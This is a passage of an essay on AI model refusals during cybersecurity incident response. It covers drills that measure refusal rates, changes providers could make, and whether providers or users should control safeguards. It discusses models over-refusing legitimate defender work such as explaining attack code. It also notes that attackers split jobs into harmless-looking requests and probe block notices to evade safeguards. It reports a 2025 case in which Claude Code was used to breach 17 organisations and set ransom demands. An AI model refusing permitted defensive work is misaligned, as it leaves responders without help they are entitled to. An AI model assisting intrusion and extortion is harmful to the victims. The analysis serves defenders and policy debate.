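The best test material is one of the team's own closed cases. The investigators already know what happened, so they can tell whether a model's answers are right, and the case is unlikely to be in the models' training data. The team replaces real passwords and personal details with invented ones but keeps the attack code. It then sends the requests in their original order and at a realistic pace, using the accounts and software it would use in an emergency.

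For each request, someone writes down the task, the model and the time. They also record whether the model answered, refused, stopped partway or handed the request to a weaker model, and whether the answer was correct. With invented numbers, the results for two hosted services and a self-hosted model might look like this:

| Task | Requests | Service A refused | Service B refused | Both refused | Self-hosted model solved, of those both refused |
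|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs for an account | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Trace copied passwords | 30 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Explain attack code | 20 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Write a rule to detect the attack | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 8 |

Cisco Talos tells security teams to start by auditing their refusal rate. A single rate would be misleading here, because service A refused 24% of all requests but 70% of requests to explain attack code. The four requests that no model handled also involved attack code, so the team needs someone on call who can work with it.

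The drill has risks. A burst of requests about malware may trigger an account rule, so it is safer to ask the provider for permission beforehand. A separate account also avoids the problem, but it won't show how the provider would treat the main one. The finished record needs protection too, because an attacker could learn from it which material stops the team's tools from working.

The team should run at least one drill on a weekend, with only the on-call staff and with the normal login switched off. The team should repeat the requests when a provider releases a new model, and every few months regardless.

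### Changes that providers could make

Defenders can work around refusals, but only the providers can reduce them. Providers could make several changes without abandoning their safeguards, though each would also help attackers somewhat.

#### Publishing crisis refusal rates

Each customer can measure its own refusals, but a provider could compare refusals across many emergencies. The provider could ask verified customers to report when an incident begins and ends, then publish the share of their requests it refused during those incidents, by type of task. One investigation can produce hundreds of similar requests, and a single large company could determine the overall rate, so the provider should also report the rate for the typical customer.

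Attackers would learn from these figures which kinds of work the service answers most readily. Grouping the figures into broad categories and delaying publication by a few months would make them less useful to attackers. A published rate might also push a provider to answer too much, since refusing nothing would bring the rate to zero. To prevent that, the provider could also publish an estimate of missed misuse for the same tasks.

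#### Separating reading from writing

A provider could be more generous with requests to explain attack evidence than with requests to write attack tools. It could distinguish them using one of the five measures Linder and colleagues propose, which is how much of an attack the model would carry out. Their examples are requests about a body of code. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit completes the main technical part, and finding targets and running the exploit against them completes most of the attack. Explaining an attack that has already happened would presumably score low on this measure.

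Anthropic and OpenAI already draw a similar distinction between their tiers of verified access, but only for approved customers. A provider could allow this work for any customer whose identity it knows.

But explanations help attackers too. CTech points out that a model able to help a researcher understand an exploit could also help an attacker improve it. Attackers can also split a large job into small requests that each look harmless, so Linder and colleagues want providers to look for patterns across requests as well. This is difficult in emergencies, because a responder working through a log also sends thousands of related requests about an attack. To tell responders from attackers, the provider would need to know who the customer is or that the customer has reported an incident.

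Reading files can also cause harm. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) describes how one person used Claude Code in 2025 to break into 17 organisations and steal data, then set ransom demands according to what each victim could pay. Working out what a victim can afford from its stolen financial records requires no attack code. The more generous rule should therefore cover commands, malicious code and system logs, but not every large collection of files that a user wants sorted.

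#### Saying when a request is blocked or downgraded

Responders can go elsewhere if they know a service has refused, but they may rely on a weaker model's answer if they don't know where it came from. Providers already show some notices, and OpenAI has a help page on unexpected safety messages. Providers could also give every refusal a distinct error code, so that customers' software doesn't treat it as an answer, and name the model that produced each response.

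Clear notices help attackers find the limits of what a service allows. The block itself can also be informative. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how guardrails can signal security problems that defenders can act on, and attackers could look for the same signal. A provider can limit what attackers learn by naming the general category of a block but not the part of the request that caused it. Withholding notices would protect the provider less than it might seem to, because a patient attacker can usually tell a poor answer from a good one.

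#### A staffed line for live incidents

Anthropic already reviews mistakes by its classifiers. In a letter that Fintable (2026) put online, it tells members of its verification programme to report suspected false positives through a form, so that staff can examine the block and improve the safeguards. A form works well for that, but a team in the middle of an attack needs a person who can act immediately.

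Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays. That is a small expense for a large AI company, although one person could not handle a widespread attack.

Attackers would call the line too, and they often claim urgency to get staff to skip checks. The provider can limit what a successful liar gains by, for example, letting staff correct mistakes and restore access that a customer already had, but not approve anyone for a higher tier. Staff would also need to confirm the caller's identity through a contact agreed in advance.

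#### Spare capacity

Even approved customers can face usage limits, which matter most in an emergency. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* page lists such limits for that tier. If a team sent each of Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions as a separate request, it would need about three hours at a limit of 100 requests a minute and about 29 hours at 10 a minute.

A provider could keep some capacity in reserve and raise usage limits for customers with a confirmed incident. The reserve costs money even though it is idle most of the time, and a flaw in widely used software could still create more demand than planned. Higher limits would also let an attacker with a stolen account do more damage before anyone noticed. The provider could raise the limits only for reading evidence, where speed helps the defender a great deal and adds less risk.

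### Who should control the safeguards

All these changes leave the provider in charge of what a model will do. Cisco Talos wants the organisation that uses the model to have the final say, an idea it calls operational sovereignty. Each organisation would set its own safeguards, so that a policy change at an AI company couldn't stop a security team's work overnight. Cisco Talos doesn't argue for removing all safeguards.

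The best argument for this view is that the user knows more than the provider. A hospital knows which server a log came from, who is asking about it and whether anyone authorised a test. CTech observes that the difference between defence and attack often depends on who gives a command and with what authority, and a provider usually can't see either. The hospital also suffers when a refusal delays its investigation, so it has a strong reason to get the balance right.

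Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders do this work "without asking anyone's permission". In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on how people use it than on how it was made. He still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts.

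These arguments work well for an honest hospital, but a rule that lets users choose their own safeguards also lets criminals choose theirs. The best argument for provider control is that a provider can stop users who won't stop voluntarily. Anthropic cut off the attacker who had targeted 17 organisations, though only after serious harm. If the attacker had been running a model on a private machine, no provider could have intervened. Linder and colleagues add that a small share of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, so a few missed attacks could do more damage than many small delays to defenders. A provider can also tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

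The large AI companies disagree about how tightly to control access. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's more restricted access in April with OpenAI's plan to reach more defenders. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that attackers don't need the most advanced models, because "even capable mid-tier systems" give them a meaningful advantage.

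Saxe proposes that companies make strong security capabilities widely available in hosted models while watching for abuse and responding quickly. He expects attackers to avoid services where dedicated teams can monitor and block them. This approach would let a provider refuse less and still keep control. But like the review of an emergency override, it would do little about a single dangerous answer.

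The choice between user and provider control therefore depends on how far open models have caught up at a given task. Talos has the stronger case on analysing attack logs, while provider control is more useful for abilities that only the newest hosted models have. If Saxe's estimate is right, provider control can keep those abilities from most attackers for a few months, until open models catch up.

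OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers widely have it. Defenders need access to the models during those months to find and repair flaws in their software. If the approval process turns away small hospitals and utilities, their systems will still have those flaws when attackers get the same abilities.
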